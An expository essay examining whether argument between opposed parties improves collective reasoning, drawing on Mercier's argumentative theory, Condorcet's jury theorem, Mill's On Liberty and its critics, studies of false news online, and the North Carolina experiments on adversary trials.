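# Whether Argument Between Opposed Parties Improves Collective Reasoning

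## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Adversarial argument is an exchange in which each party argues for its own side and against the other's. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, in *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), gives the example of Sarah and Martin, a couple choosing between two apartments. Sarah prefers the one in Soho. If Martin only says that he prefers the one in Brooklyn, she has little reason to change her mind. So he points out that the rent is lower and his commute would be shorter. She answers that her own commute would be longer and that the Soho apartment has more room. He replies that she travels to work only twice a week, while he goes every weekday. By the end, each has had to weigh things the other noticed, and Mercier expects them to make a better choice as a result.

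Courts, parliaments and scientific journals are based partly on the expectation that a group, or someone listening to it, reaches more accurate beliefs when opposed parties argue than when they do not. People who make this claim can mean different things by it, and evidence for one version may not be evidence for another.

### Three versions of the claim

Sarah and Martin illustrate mutual correction, in which each arguer hears the other's reasons and revises their own view. A researcher can test this by recording what the arguers believe before and after they talk, and checking whether they have moved towards the right answer.

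Sometimes the people arguing don't have to change their minds, because a third party hears both sides and settles the question. In this report, that person or group is the decider, and an advocate is anyone who argues for one side, whether from conviction, by assignment or for pay. In ancient Athens, courts of 200 jurors listened to the parties and then decided by simple majority, with no formal discussion among the jurors (Mercier and Claidière, 2021, *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*). The modern adversary trial, with a lawyer for each side, also separates arguing from deciding. The test of such a system is whether the verdict is right more often than it would otherwise have been, not whether the advocates persuade each other.

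The claim can also concern a whole community over a long period. Suppose two researchers defend rival theories for forty years without changing their minds, while the students and newcomers who follow the debate gradually move towards the better-supported theory. Someone who interviewed only the two researchers would conclude that argument had failed, but surveying the field a generation later would lead to the opposite conclusion.

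### Confirmation bias, for and against

The standard worry about this claim is that people do not argue impartially. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, produce and favour reasons for what one already believes. Psychologists also call it myside bias when it protects one's own position. *Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) takes its definition from the psychologist Nickerson, who described handling evidence in ways "partial to existing beliefs, expectations, or a hypothesis in hand". In one experiment that Mercier reviews, participants said which of two paintings they thought other people would prefer, then used the titles of reviews to choose which ones to read. They tended to pick reviews whose titles suggested praise for the painting they had named.

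The bias also operates when there is nothing to read. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents. They then look for support for that answer, find some, and stop, although a quick check would show that if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Ability doesn't reliably prevent the bias. In some of the studies that Mercier cites, the best reasoners or the best-informed people were the most biased.

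This seems to count against the claim, because two people who look only for their own side's reasons may each leave the conversation with more reasons and a firmer opinion. People who agree from the start may do even worse, adding unexamined reasons for their shared view until they hold it in a more extreme form, which is called group polarisation. Bias can also distort any agreement a group reaches. *Confirmation Bias in Social Networks* (2022) presents a mathematical model in which some of the evidence is ambiguous and each member of a network can interpret it in their own way. Biased members can reach only two kinds of consensus, one slanted to the left and the other to the right. However, the network also fails to learn the truth in the long run when its members interpret the ambiguous evidence impartially, so bias is not the only cause of failure.

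Some theorists think the bias helps, or at least does little harm, when people reason with others who disagree. Mercier and Sperber hold that human reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments, so we should expect people who are trying to convince others to search for reasons on one side. They argue that this allows a division of labour. Martin could try to foresee every objection to the Brooklyn apartment: that Sarah has had the longer commute for years, that the new route runs through unpleasant streets, that she would travel at rush hour. But most of that effort would be wasted, and it is easier for him to make his case and let Sarah raise the objections that matter to her, since she is motivated to find them. Experiments on mock jurors are consistent with this view. People who are poor at anticipating objections to their own view readily find objections to someone else's, and when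 researchers gave mock jurors an alternative to the verdict they had chosen, nearly all of them could argue against it.

A division of labour is useless unless somebody combines the two halves, so much depends on how people evaluate other people's arguments, as distinct from how they produce their own. Mercier holds that people are biased and lazy when they produce arguments but demanding and fairly objective when they evaluate them. One classic experiment gave students arguments for introducing a comprehensive exam in their final year. Some heard strong arguments, such as that graduate schools preferred applicants who had passed one. Others heard only weak ones, such as a graduate student's remark that undergraduates should sit such exams because graduate students had to. Among students whom the exam would affect, the strong arguments changed far more minds.

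That evidence shows that people can tell good reasons from bad when they have something at stake, but not that they do so when they dislike the conclusion. The evidence on that is harder to interpret, because someone who rejects an argument may have judged it unfairly, or may have judged it fairly and then thought of objections that nobody was there to answer. Mercier favours the second explanation when people read a challenge to their opinion and end up more confident in it. But he also lists as an open question whether prior beliefs bias evaluation itself. If they bias it strongly, hearing both sides helps much less than it seems to.

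### Better than what?

The claim that argument improves beliefs compares argument with something else and presupposes that the question has a right answer. The second condition is not always met. When Mercier and Claidière asked groups how much compensation a worker should get for losing a little finger, they could record how opinions shifted, but they drew no strong conclusion because they had no correct sum to measure them against.

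Researchers can compare argument between opposed parties with three alternatives. The easiest to beat is usually one person thinking alone. Beating that person proves little about opposition, because two people bring more knowledge and more hours of work than one, and might have done just as well by cooperating. A fairer comparison is a neutral investigator, who finds and reports the evidence on both sides. If the investigator has the same time and money as the two advocates combined, any remaining difference has more to do with opposition than with effort. The third alternative is a majority vote without discussion, which provides a baseline for the accuracy the same group achieves by arguing.

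That baseline can be surprisingly high. The reason is a theorem that the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct, and it needs two assumptions, which Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, set out as follows:

- Independence: whether one voter is right has no bearing on the probability that another is right.
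- Competence: every voter has the same probability of being right, and it is greater than one half.

Given both, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (through odd numbers, which rule out ties) and approaches certainty.

If three voters are each right with probability 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, where the 3 is included because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is right in both cases, so its probability of being right is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. This rises to about 0.68 with five such voters and about 0.98 with 101. The majority does better than a single voter only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If three voters are each right with probability 0.4, their majority is right with probability only 0.352.

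Whether argument appears to improve reasoning can therefore depend on the comparison. If three people argue and then get the answer right 63 times in 100, they have done better than their average member but worse than if they had voted without arguing.

Real votes rarely meet the independence assumption, though, even when they are secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) stresses the role of common causes. Jurors who never speak to one another have still heard the same witness and sat in the same hot room, and a lying witness will mislead many of them at once. Suppose the shared evidence is sound in three cases out of four, and each juror is then right with probability 0.7, while in the fourth case it is misleading and each is right with probability only 0.3. Each juror is still right 60% of the time overall. But a majority of three is now right with probability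 0.642, and adding jurors without limit raises this to 0.75, not to 1, because a huge jury will almost always get the misleading cases wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann also report that if voters who are right with probability 0.6 each copy an opinion leader one time in six or more, very large groups are no longer nearly certain to be right.

Discussion may make this worse, because people who talk influence one another, but it may also make each of them more likely to be right. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger. Mercier and Claidière tested the effect of discussion with 1,958 visitors to a science festival in 11 French towns, divided into 33 groups. Participants answered a question silently for about five minutes, then could discuss it with their neighbours for ten. Thirteen groups got demonstrable questions, whose correct answer can be proved to someone who did not find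 it. One of these questions was a version of the bat and ball problem. A majority had the right answer in 2 of these groups before discussion and in all 13 afterwards.

Questions of fact gave a more mixed result. Asked how many elevators the Empire State Building has, most people guessed too low, and discussion moved the average guess closer to the truth in all six groups. Individual guesses also improved when people were asked how many goals teams scored at the 2010 football World Cup, with the average error falling from 96 goals to 52. Yet the group's average guess became more accurate in only two of the four groups and less accurate in the other two. Discussion had mainly made wild guesses less extreme, and averaging was already cancelling those out. So on the World Cup question, discussion looks clearly better than individuals guessing alone, but no better than averaging their guesses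 without discussion.

This is good evidence about discussion, with two reservations. The silent phase always came first, so extra time may account for part of the gain, although answers improved faster once people could talk. The organisers also told participants to aim for a consensus, which is quite different from asking them to oppose each other.

*Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2022) presents a model that suggests why discussion might improve on a vote alone. Suppose two of three jurors have taken in a witness's report that points weakly to guilt, and one of those two also knows of a possible motive. Only the third juror has understood the alibi, which outweighs the report and the motive together. Without discussion, the jurors vote two to one for conviction, against the balance of the evidence. Their vote counts the witness's report twice and gives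 the juror with the strongest evidence no more weight than the others. Voting can also miss clues that mean something only in combination, when no single voter holds them all. Discussion can correct each of these faults by spreading the evidence among the voters.

Discussion can also make the double counting worse. Dietrich and Spiekermann find that it may lower the majority's accuracy when people start with entirely separate evidence, when they are bad at sharing but very good at absorbing, or when some pieces of evidence are much easier to share or absorb than others. In the last case, a simple statistic may reach every juror while a complicated argument stays with the juror who thought of it. The model covers the pooling of evidence but includes no rebuttal, so it doesn't show what opposition adds.

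### Five questions for every case

In a recent survey of the research on groups, Mercier (2025), in *Reasoning and Argumentation*, concludes that discussion helps when the members share incentives but disagree about something. Both conditions can fail, and they are not the only ones on which the benefit might depend. Five questions apply to any setting in which people, or machines, argue against each other:

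1. Is the disagreement real, or has someone told the parties to disagree?
2. Are the sides comparably strong in skill, resources and access to evidence?
3. Can the other side, or the hearer, check the evidence that each side offers?
4. Can the hearer tell a better argument from a worse one?
5. Does the hearer want the truth, or something else, such as a quick decision or a particular winner?

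## Mill's argument for free discussion

In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill made the best-known case for letting people who disagree argue in public. He held that neither a government nor the public has any right to silence an opinion, even if only one person holds it. In the England of his day, he worried more about social stigma than about the law. He thought people who could lose their living by admitting to an unpopular view would keep quiet, much as if they faced prison.

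### The four grounds

Near the end of the chapter Mill lists four reasons for leaving an opinion free:

1. It may be true.
2. If it is false, it may still contain part of the truth, which the accepted opinion lacks.
3. Even if the accepted opinion is the whole truth, most people who never hear it contested will hold it as a prejudice, with little grasp of the reasons for it.
4. In time they may also lose hold of what it means.

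The first two of Mill's four reasons concern finding the truth, and the last two concern understanding a truth that people already have. An experiment that counts right answers can therefore test only the first two, because someone could get every answer right without understanding what the answers mean or why they are right.

The first reason depends on Mill's view of how people correct their mistakes. Individuals and whole ages have been certain of things that later turned out to be false. People can correct such mistakes, but not by experience alone, because they have to discuss what it means. Discussion can correct an opinion only if those who think it false are free to say why. So the best ground for trusting an opinion on a disputed matter is that its critics have had every chance to refute it and failed. Silencing the critics removes that ground. Mill applied this even to Newton's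 physics, which he thought people were entitled to feel sure about. Fifty-six years later, Einstein published the theory of gravity that replaced Newton's.

Mill considers the objection that governments levy taxes and fight wars on judgements that may be wrong, so they should also be free to suppress opinions they judge to be false and harmful. He answers that acting on an opinion is different from preventing anyone from refuting it. A government that levies an unjust tax can learn of its mistake from the people who complain, unless it bans their complaints. Good intentions don't remove the danger. Mill thought the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius was the gentlest of rulers and perhaps the most enlightened man of his time. Yet Marcus persecuted the Christians because he sincerely believed that their religion would break society apart.

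Mill's second reason applies when each side has part of the truth, which he thinks is more common than one side being right and the other wrong. His example is Rousseau, who attacked civilisation when nearly all educated Europeans admired it. Mill thinks they were closer to the truth than Rousseau, but that Rousseau saw something they had missed about the worth of a simple life and the harm done by an artificial one. Condorcet's theorem doesn't cover such cases, because neither option is simply correct and a vote can only pick the side closer to the truth.

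The third reason is about people who know only their own side. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. Someone who has learned that burning uses up oxygen, but cannot say what was wrong with phlogiston, has a true belief but does not understand the grounds for it. Mill makes an exception for mathematics, where he thinks there is nothing to be said for the wrong answer. That may be so for someone who has already followed the proof. But people who think the ball costs 10 cents believe they have a reason, and at the French science festival discussion helped such people see their mistake.

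Mill supports his fourth reason with an example from religion. He says that most Christians of his time repeated that the poor are blessed but lived by the customs of their nation and class, whereas the early Christians, who had to defend their creed against opponents, felt its full meaning. This is weak evidence, because the early Christians had also chosen their religion, often at some risk, while Mill's neighbours had inherited theirs. That difference alone might explain the contrast.

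### Who is supposed to learn

Mill does not expect opponents to persuade each other. He admits that free discussion often makes people more sectarian, because they reject a truth all the more violently when an opponent states it. The benefit goes to "the calmer and more disinterested bystander", who hears both sides and has no stake in either. He praises people who correct their opinions by listening to criticism, and says that nobody ever became wise in any other way, but he thinks such people are rare. His case for public argument therefore relies mostly on listeners who judge between the sides, and on opinion changing slowly across a whole society.

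Mill wants people to hear opposing arguments "from persons who actually believe them". A teacher who summarises the opposing case in order to refute it will usually present a version that is easy to refute. A believer has had reason to look for the strongest version and will notice when a reply misses the point. Where no believers can be found, Mill recommends inventing opponents and giving them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could think of. He doesn't say how much is lost by replacing real opponents with invented ones, which psychologists later studied in experiments with assigned and sincere dissenters.

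Mill also wants opposing sides to be defended about equally well, which ending censorship would not guarantee. He says that in the great political disputes, such as that between equality and property, both sides must be defended with "equal talent and energy", or one will get more than its due. He thinks few people can judge fairly between two sides when only one has an advocate.

### Milton, Holmes and whether truth prevails

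More than two centuries before Mill, the poet John Milton was more confident than Mill that truth would win in open debate. In June 1643 the English Parliament issued an order, reprinted by Fordham University, against what it called scandalous, seditious and unlicensed papers and books. As Solomon explains in *History Speaks*, Milton responded in 1644 by urging Parliament to abandon licensing, which required printers to get official approval before publishing. In *The Areopagitica* he argues that even a wise licenser would be a bad judge of new ideas, because his office requires him to approve only what most people already accept. Milton would rather let truth and falsehood be argued openly, and asks "who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?"

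Milton's tolerance had limits. He objected to censorship before publication but, as the American free-speech organisation FIRE points out, objected much less to censorship afterwards. The study guide LitCharts quotes his refusal to tolerate "popery, and open superstition", which excluded Catholics from the debate.

Mill rejects the idea, which he attributes to Samuel Johnson, that truth always survives persecution. He calls it "idle sentimentality" to suppose that truth has some special power against the dungeon and the stake. By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. Later persecutors rooted out Protestantism in Spain, Italy, Flanders and the Austrian empire. These cases don't contradict Milton, since persecution is not a free and open encounter, but they matter to Mill's argument because censorship would do little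 lasting harm if truth always won in the end. The one advantage he grants to truth is that people can rediscover it. A true opinion may be lost several times before it is found again at a time when it escapes persecution long enough to take hold.

Sixty years after *On Liberty*, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. put the argument in the form most people now know. The defendants in *Abrams v. United States* (1919) had distributed leaflets against American intervention in revolutionary Russia. The National Constitution Center records that they received twenty-year sentences under the Sedition Act of 1918 and that the Supreme Court upheld their convictions. In a passage of his dissent reproduced by the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2018), Holmes starts from human error, as Mill does, and observes that time has upset many faiths people once fought for. He concludes that the best test of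 an idea's truth is whether it can "get itself accepted in the competition of the market".

A textbook chapter, *Seditious Libel and Incitement to Illegal Action*, traces this idea to concepts that *On Liberty* had made popular. The idea does owe something to Mill, but Holmes asks whether an idea wins acceptance, while Mill asks whether it has survived criticism. If nine people in ten reject a theory because they find it dull or frightening, and none of them can answer the evidence for it, the theory has failed Holmes's test but is doing well on Mill's. Mill could not have used acceptance as his measure, because he thought that accepted opinions were usually only part of the truth and that ninety-nine people in a hundred are unable to judge any question whose answer isn't obvious. On the great practical questions, he wanted society to give extra encouragement to whichever side was in the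 minority, which a market doesn't do.

Holmes may have meant only the more cautious claim that acceptance after open competition is better evidence of truth than a government's approval, and Mill would probably have agreed. But nothing in the passage corresponds to Mill's third and fourth reasons, which concern people who hold a true opinion without understanding it.

Holmes and Mill drew the limits of free speech in similar places. According to the University of Baltimore's *Abrams v. United States*, Holmes would have let the government suppress speech that threatened to interfere immediately with the law's pressing purposes, when only an immediate check could save the country. Mill, in a footnote about people who defend killing tyrants, would have let the state punish someone for urging a particular killing only if an overt act followed and was probably connected with the urging.

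### Three objections

James Fitzjames Stephen, a lawyer who later became a judge, attacked Mill in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). Gray, in *Mill*, calls him by far Mill's most formidable English critic of the nineteenth century. Like Mill, Stephen was a utilitarian, and he thought the value of liberty depended on the circumstances. The foreword to Liberty Fund's edition, *Stephen’s Critique of Mill’s Idea of Liberty* (1993), says he rejected any simple principle and wanted to compare the advantages of liberty and compulsion in each case.

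Stephen rejected Mill's first reason, denying that people who suppress an opinion must be assuming their own infallibility. Lawmakers may have plenty of good reasons to let people deny that London Bridge exists, he wrote, but avoiding a claim to infallibility is not one of them. He argued that we can be sure enough of some things to act on them, and that a lawmaker may also ban an opinion because it is dangerous, whether or not it is false. Sidgwick, in *Review of Fitzjames Stephen, Liberty, Equality, Fraternity*, criticized much of the book but thought that Stephen had found the right arguments to use against *On Liberty*.

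Stephen is right that a censor need not assume he is infallible. He needs only to think that he is probably correct and that the error would do harm. But Mill's argument doesn't depend on that assumption. Suppose a censor is right about 95 of the 100 opinions he bans. The other five are true, and the ban removes the usual means of discovering which five. It also removes the means of discovering that he was right about 95 and not 60. Mill makes the same reply about danger, since people can also be mistaken about whether an opinion is harmful. The reply is less convincing when a ban is brief or covers only one country, because critics elsewhere can still expose the error.

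The philosopher Alvin Goldman and the economist James Cox, in *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas* (1996), attack the comparison of free discussion with a market. Economists can show that a perfectly competitive market is efficient, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. That result takes people's preferences as given. If most customers prefer sweet cereal to healthy cereal, an efficient market supplies sweet cereal. Likewise, if most readers want to be entertained or reassured, competing publishers will entertain or reassure them. To conclude that truth will win, we would have to add that people want true beliefs above other things and can recognise them. Economic theory contains neither assumption, so it gives no general reason to expect truth from free competition in ideas.

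This objection to Holmes's metaphor seems decisive to me, but it does less damage to Mill, who never relied on a theorem about markets. He claimed that people make mistakes and that every alternative to open criticism makes those mistakes harder to find. Goldman and Cox also allow that competition can favour truth in some cases. Farmers who pay for weather forecasts lose money when the forecasts are wrong, so they have a reason to drop a bad forecaster and can usually tell when they should. By contrast, an individual voter loses almost nothing by holding a false belief about foreign trade.

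The third objection is that freedom to speak is worth little to someone who cannot reach an audience. The American law professor Jerome Barron argued in *Access to the Press* (1967) that a few private owners decided which views the public would hear, and that a constitution restraining only the government left their power untouched. He proposed a legal right of access to the press. The Supreme Court rejected one version of this right in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), striking down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had attacked. The Court reasoned in part that editors might avoid controversy rather than have to print replies, so the public would hear less argument than before.

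That is a good reply to Barron's remedy, but it does not answer his complaint. Mill's own condition of equal talent and energy implies that unequal access can defeat the purpose of free discussion. His argument still gives a reason to prefer remedies that add speakers, such as public money for new outlets, over remedies that silence the loud ones.

### True and false claims online

Social media let researchers observe what happens when true and false claims circulate with few restrictions. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), the largest early study, covered about 126,000 chains of retweets on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, in which some 3 million people passed on stories that six fact-checking organisations had judged true or false. A false story was 70% more likely to be retweeted than a true one. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people,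 while the most successful 1% of false chains reached between 1,000 and 100,000. The gap remained when the researchers removed automated accounts.

Fact-checkers choose which stories to check, and their choices might have distorted the comparison. So the researchers had students assess about 13,000 more chains that no fact-checker had covered, and found much the same pattern.

Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, compared true and false chains of equal size in the same data. Most of the other differences disappeared, including those in speed and depth. Falsehoods seem to spread differently only because people are somewhat more likely to pass them on, and a small difference in that likelihood can produce a large difference in chain size. If each person who shares a story leads 0.90 others to share it on average, the average chain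 contains 1/(1 − 0.90) = 10 people. If the figure is 0.95, it contains 20.

These results count against the idea that truth wins the competition for attention, but people may share what they don't believe. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein, Mosleh and colleagues (2021) showed about 1,000 Americans 36 news headlines, half of them true. They asked some participants whether each headline was accurate, and others whether they would share it. The first group called true headlines accurate about 56 percentage points more often than false ones. The second group was willing to share true headlines only about 6 points more often than false ones, but headlines that suited their politics about 20 points more often than those that didn't. People were much better at judging headlines than at choosing which to share, which is more encouraging for Mill's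 bystander than for Holmes's market. Still, the participants saw only headlines, and nobody argued with them.

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin, Ugander and Saveski, 2025) came closer to testing the effect of an answer. On X (formerly Twitter), users can propose a correction to a misleading post, and the platform displays it if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. The study tracked about 40,000 posts for which users had proposed notes, and used similar posts without a displayed note to estimate what would otherwise have happened. Reposts fell by about 46% after a note appeared, but by only about 11% over the whole life of a post, because most reposts came before the note. The study measured sharing, so these figures don't show how many readers changed their minds.

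## Trials with two advocates and the North Carolina experiments

A trial gives Mill's disinterested bystander an official job, as the judge or juror who has to settle the question.

In England and the United States, each side's lawyer calls and questions witnesses, the opposing lawyer cross-examines them, and the judge or jury mostly listens. In most of continental Europe, the judge does most of the questioning. The law professor Mirjan Damaska described the continental procedure in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975). The judge reads a file that summarises what the witnesses know, asks each of them to tell their story, and then asks questions. The lawyers can add questions, but by then the judge has obtained most of the information. Finally, both sides argue about what the evidence means.

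Many people, including Freedman in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*, defend the first kind of trial, the adversary trial, as a protection for individual rights. But a procedure that protects rights could still lead to more factual errors than another would. Lawyers had been arguing for at least a century about which kind of trial was better at finding the truth when researchers at the University of North Carolina began to test parts of the question in the laboratory in the early 1970s.

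### Fuller's argument

The North Carolina experiments were designed to test an argument made by the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. Fuller was the main author of a 1958 statement on lawyers' responsibilities, published by a joint conference of the American Bar Association and the Association of American Law Schools. According to Legal History Blog (2023), his 1954 draft focused on why lawyers serve the public when they represent unpopular clients, and he expanded the section on courtroom advocates only in the 1957 version. He returned to the subject in an essay, "The Adversary System".

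Fuller's argument starts with someone who has to investigate and decide a case alone. They need a tentative theory of the case to tell which questions are worth asking, but they soon start treating the theory as a conclusion. Evidence that fits it impresses them strongly, and they pay less attention to the rest. This is confirmation bias, and it develops even though they started with no side. Fuller called it the tendency "to judge too swiftly in terms of the familiar" and did not think it was limited to lazy or prejudiced people.

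Suppose a shop burns down at night, and the owner has large debts and a new insurance policy. A judge who has seen a dozen insurance frauds will recognise the pattern. She asks about the debts, the policy and where the owner was that evening, and each answer seems to fit. She may never ask about the wiring in the shop next door. If the owner has an advocate, he will raise the possibility of an accident from the start and keep raising it until all the evidence is in. The other advocate will do the same for fraud. Fuller thought that this would keep both interpretations open long enough for the details of the case to be examined.

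Unlike Mill, Fuller did not need opponents who believe what they say. He accepted a paid lawyer, provided the lawyer really opposes the other side. Freedman describes a treason trial in communist Bulgaria in which the defence lawyer announced that his duty was to help the prosecution find the objective truth. He ridiculed his client's defence, and the state executed the client. The authorities later found that the verdict was wrong. Two lawyers took part in that trial, but neither kept the question of guilt open by arguing for the client. The case is weak evidence for Fuller, though, because a court under such a government may not have been trying to find the truth.

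People often combine Fuller's argument with the claim that advocates search harder for evidence because they want to win. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) quote a typical statement of this claim, that a skilled advocate on each side makes it most likely that "all relevant facts will be ferreted out". Either claim could be true without the other. Fuller's concerns what the decider does with the evidence, so it could be true even if two advocates found exactly what one investigator would have found. Advocates could also search harder than anyone else even if the decider never jumped to conclusions. The North Carolina researchers tested the two claims separately.

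### The same facts from one presenter or two

The social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, with a graduate student, Allan Lind, published the test of Fuller's claim in 1972. They wrote a case about a tavern brawl in which a man was attacked and used force in return. College students heard 50 short statements of fact and had to decide whether he had acted in lawful self-defence. Half of the statements suggested that he had, and half that he hadn't.

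In *Book Review* (1977), Diamond and Zeisel described how the researchers biased half of the students who would decide the case. They read these students a series of similar cases, most of which had turned out to be unlawful, so that they would expect guilt in the new one. Some students then heard all 50 facts from one person. Others heard the 25 incriminating facts from someone at a table marked "prosecution" and the other 25 from someone at a table marked "defense". The single presenter also kept the two sets of facts apart, so almost the only difference was who read them out.

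The number of presenters made no significant difference among students without the bias. Among those who expected guilt, more decided against the defendant when a single person presented the facts. Damaska reports that this difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it, but he doesn't give its size. It was largest halfway through, when the students had heard only the incriminating facts. By then, biased students with a single presenter had moved further towards a judgment of guilt than those with two presenters.

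Fuller would have predicted the halfway result, but there is another explanation. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people expect a prosecutor to slant the facts, so they make allowances, whereas they assume a single presenter is balanced and listen less critically. If so, knowing that the speaker had a side protected the deciders, and warning them of this might have worked as well as adding a second advocate.

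The side that spoke last also had more influence, whichever side it was. This fits Fuller's account less well, because if deciders generally settled on the first pattern they recognised, the side that spoke first should have had the advantage. Perhaps the students remembered the later facts better. The order of speaking swayed them although it had no bearing on what had happened in the tavern. Such an effect would matter in real courts, where one side has to speak last. Damaska notes that on the continent the defence must have the last word in the closing arguments.

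It is harder to say whether the students who heard two presenters judged *better*, because the case had no right answer to check them against. Damaska points out that the students who followed their bias may have been correct and those who resisted it mistaken. This is a serious possibility because the facts were evenly split. Suppose someone starts out thinking guilt is three times as likely as innocence, then hears 25 equally strong facts on each side. The facts cancel out, so they should still think guilt is three times as likely. The earlier cases were also relevant, in a sense, because someone who knows that most such acts are unlawful has some reason to expect the same of the next one. Courts have good reasons to tell jurors to ignore such expectations, but ignoring them does not always lead to the truth.

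A logical decider would have reached the same conclusion from the same facts however many people read them out. So the experiment shows that at least some of the biased students were reasoning badly, but not which ones. To find out, the researchers would have needed cases with known answers, including some where the expectation of guilt was wrong.

A procedure that prevents wrongful convictions may not be more accurate overall. If a new procedure saves 5 innocent defendants from conviction but acquits 10 more guilty ones, it makes 5 more mistakes than the old one. Many people would still prefer it, since convicting the innocent seems much worse than acquitting the guilty. As Damaska says, that preference is a judgement about which errors matter most, not about which procedure finds the truth.

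### Whether advocates search harder

In the 1973 experiment, 104 first-year law students played the lawyers in a more detailed version of the brawl. Zemp had knocked his friend Adams to the floor and thrown something at him, and Adams had stabbed Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass. Each student had five chances to buy facts about the case, using points they believed were worth money. Each new fact cost more than the last, much as the later stages of a real investigation take more work. The students then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

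Lind and colleagues told half of the students to act as advocates, and that their pay depended partly on winning. They told the others, who were in effect neutral investigators, to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and that the result would not affect their pay. They also told each student which of these roles the other lawyer had. Finally, they controlled the evidence, so that 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts that a student bought would favour the student's side. (For the neutral investigators, they had to define a "side" for the purpose of comparison.)

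Advocates bought significantly more facts than neutral investigators only when 25% of the facts favoured them. In that case they bought about 26 on average, and neutral investigators bought about 20. When the evidence was balanced, both groups bought about 22. When it mostly favoured the advocates, they bought about 18 and the neutral investigators 23, though that difference could have been due to chance. Lind and colleagues' explanation is that neutral investigators can stop when they are confident of the answer, while advocates can stop when they have enough facts to win, which happens early if the evidence favours them and late if it doesn't.

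A losing advocate's extra work added little to the total. When the evidence was lopsided, two opposing advocates bought an average of 44.5 facts between them, and two neutral investigators bought 42.5. The judge did not receive more information from advocates either. In lopsided cases, pairs of advocates passed on about 18 distinct facts and pairs of neutral investigators about 20, with no statistically reliable difference.

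Diamond and Zeisel doubt that even the extra effort in weak cases would appear outside the laboratory. Each student had only one case, but a real lawyer has many and might negotiate a plea when the evidence is discouraging, then spend the time on a client with better prospects. An experiment could test this by giving each student several cases of varying strength. The lawyer's choice would probably depend on how much time and money were available.

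Argument in one trial might improve the evidence in later ones, a possibility that neither the researchers nor their critics considered. Freedman reports an example from the legal scholar John Mitchell. In one community, defence lawyers in drug cases kept telling juries that the prosecution had nothing but one police officer's word. After four acquittals, the police started to use hidden transmitters and marked money, which gave later juries much better evidence. This is an anecdote, but the mechanism is plausible, and an experiment with a fixed supply of facts could not detect it.

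### Whether two partial selections make a fair sample

When they passed on their facts, the students acting as advocates left out almost everything that could hurt their side. Those acting as neutral investigators passed on facts for each side in nearly the same proportions as they had found them. This leaves open whether a judge who heard both advocates got a balanced picture.

Lind and colleagues paired students to find out which facts would have reached the judge. The table gives the approximate share of facts that favoured one party, here called A, before and after the lawyers selected them. Where both lawyers had the same role, the figures for 75% are the figures for 25% with the parties swapped.

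| Share of discovered facts favouring A | Reported by two neutral investigators | Reported by an advocate for A and a neutral investigator | Reported by two opposing advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 88% | 64% |

Two opposing advocates gave an accurate picture when the evidence was balanced. When it was lopsided, they made the weaker side look stronger than it was, because the advocate with the weaker case bought more facts. That advocate bought 27.5 on average, of which a quarter, or about 7, were favourable. The advocate with the stronger case bought 17, of which three quarters, or about 13, were favourable. If each passes on only the favourable facts, the judge receives about 20, and 7 of them, or 35%, support the weaker side, which is very close to the 36% in the table. If both had bought 22, the judge would have received 5.5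 facts for the weaker side and 16.5 for the stronger, or exactly 25% to 75%.

Two one-sided selections of evidence therefore make a fair sample only if both advocates search equally hard. Otherwise, the sample favours whichever side did more work. Here the side with the weaker case worked harder, but a rich client with a strong case could bias the sample the other way. When an advocate faced a neutral investigator, the sample was also biased, by about 10 percentage points and always in the advocate's favour. Lind and colleagues compare this arrangement to German criminal courts, where the defence lawyer works for the client but the prosecutor is less of an advocate than in America.

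The researchers thought that helping the weaker side could make trials more accurate, because the first evidence found may by chance be unrepresentative. Neutral investigators would report that evidence as they found it, while advocates would make it look more even. Suppose the full evidence in a case is evenly balanced, but the facts found happen to split 25% to 75%. Advocates would show the judge 36% for the weaker side, which is closer to the true 50%. But if the full evidence also splits 25% to 75%, the neutral report is right and the advocates' report is off by 11 points. Lind and colleagues acknowledge this drawback in a footnote.

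The advocate with the weaker case searches harder whether or not the early evidence is misleading. Whether the tilt helps therefore depends on how often early evidence misleads people, which the experiment couldn't measure. Buying more facts in the experiment could not reveal that the first ones had been misleading, because the researchers fixed the proportion in advance. The neutral investigators gave the more accurate account of the evidence that the students found.

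The tilt may also affect verdicts less than it affects percentages. A split of 36% to 64% favors the same side as one of 25% to 75%, so a judge who only asks which side has more support would decide both cases alike. The difference would matter more to a judge who convicts only on overwhelming proof. Judges who know that advocates select their facts can also allow for it, by asking why an advocate who searched so hard found so little. The 1973 experiment had no judge to make such inferences, since it ended when the students had chosen their facts.

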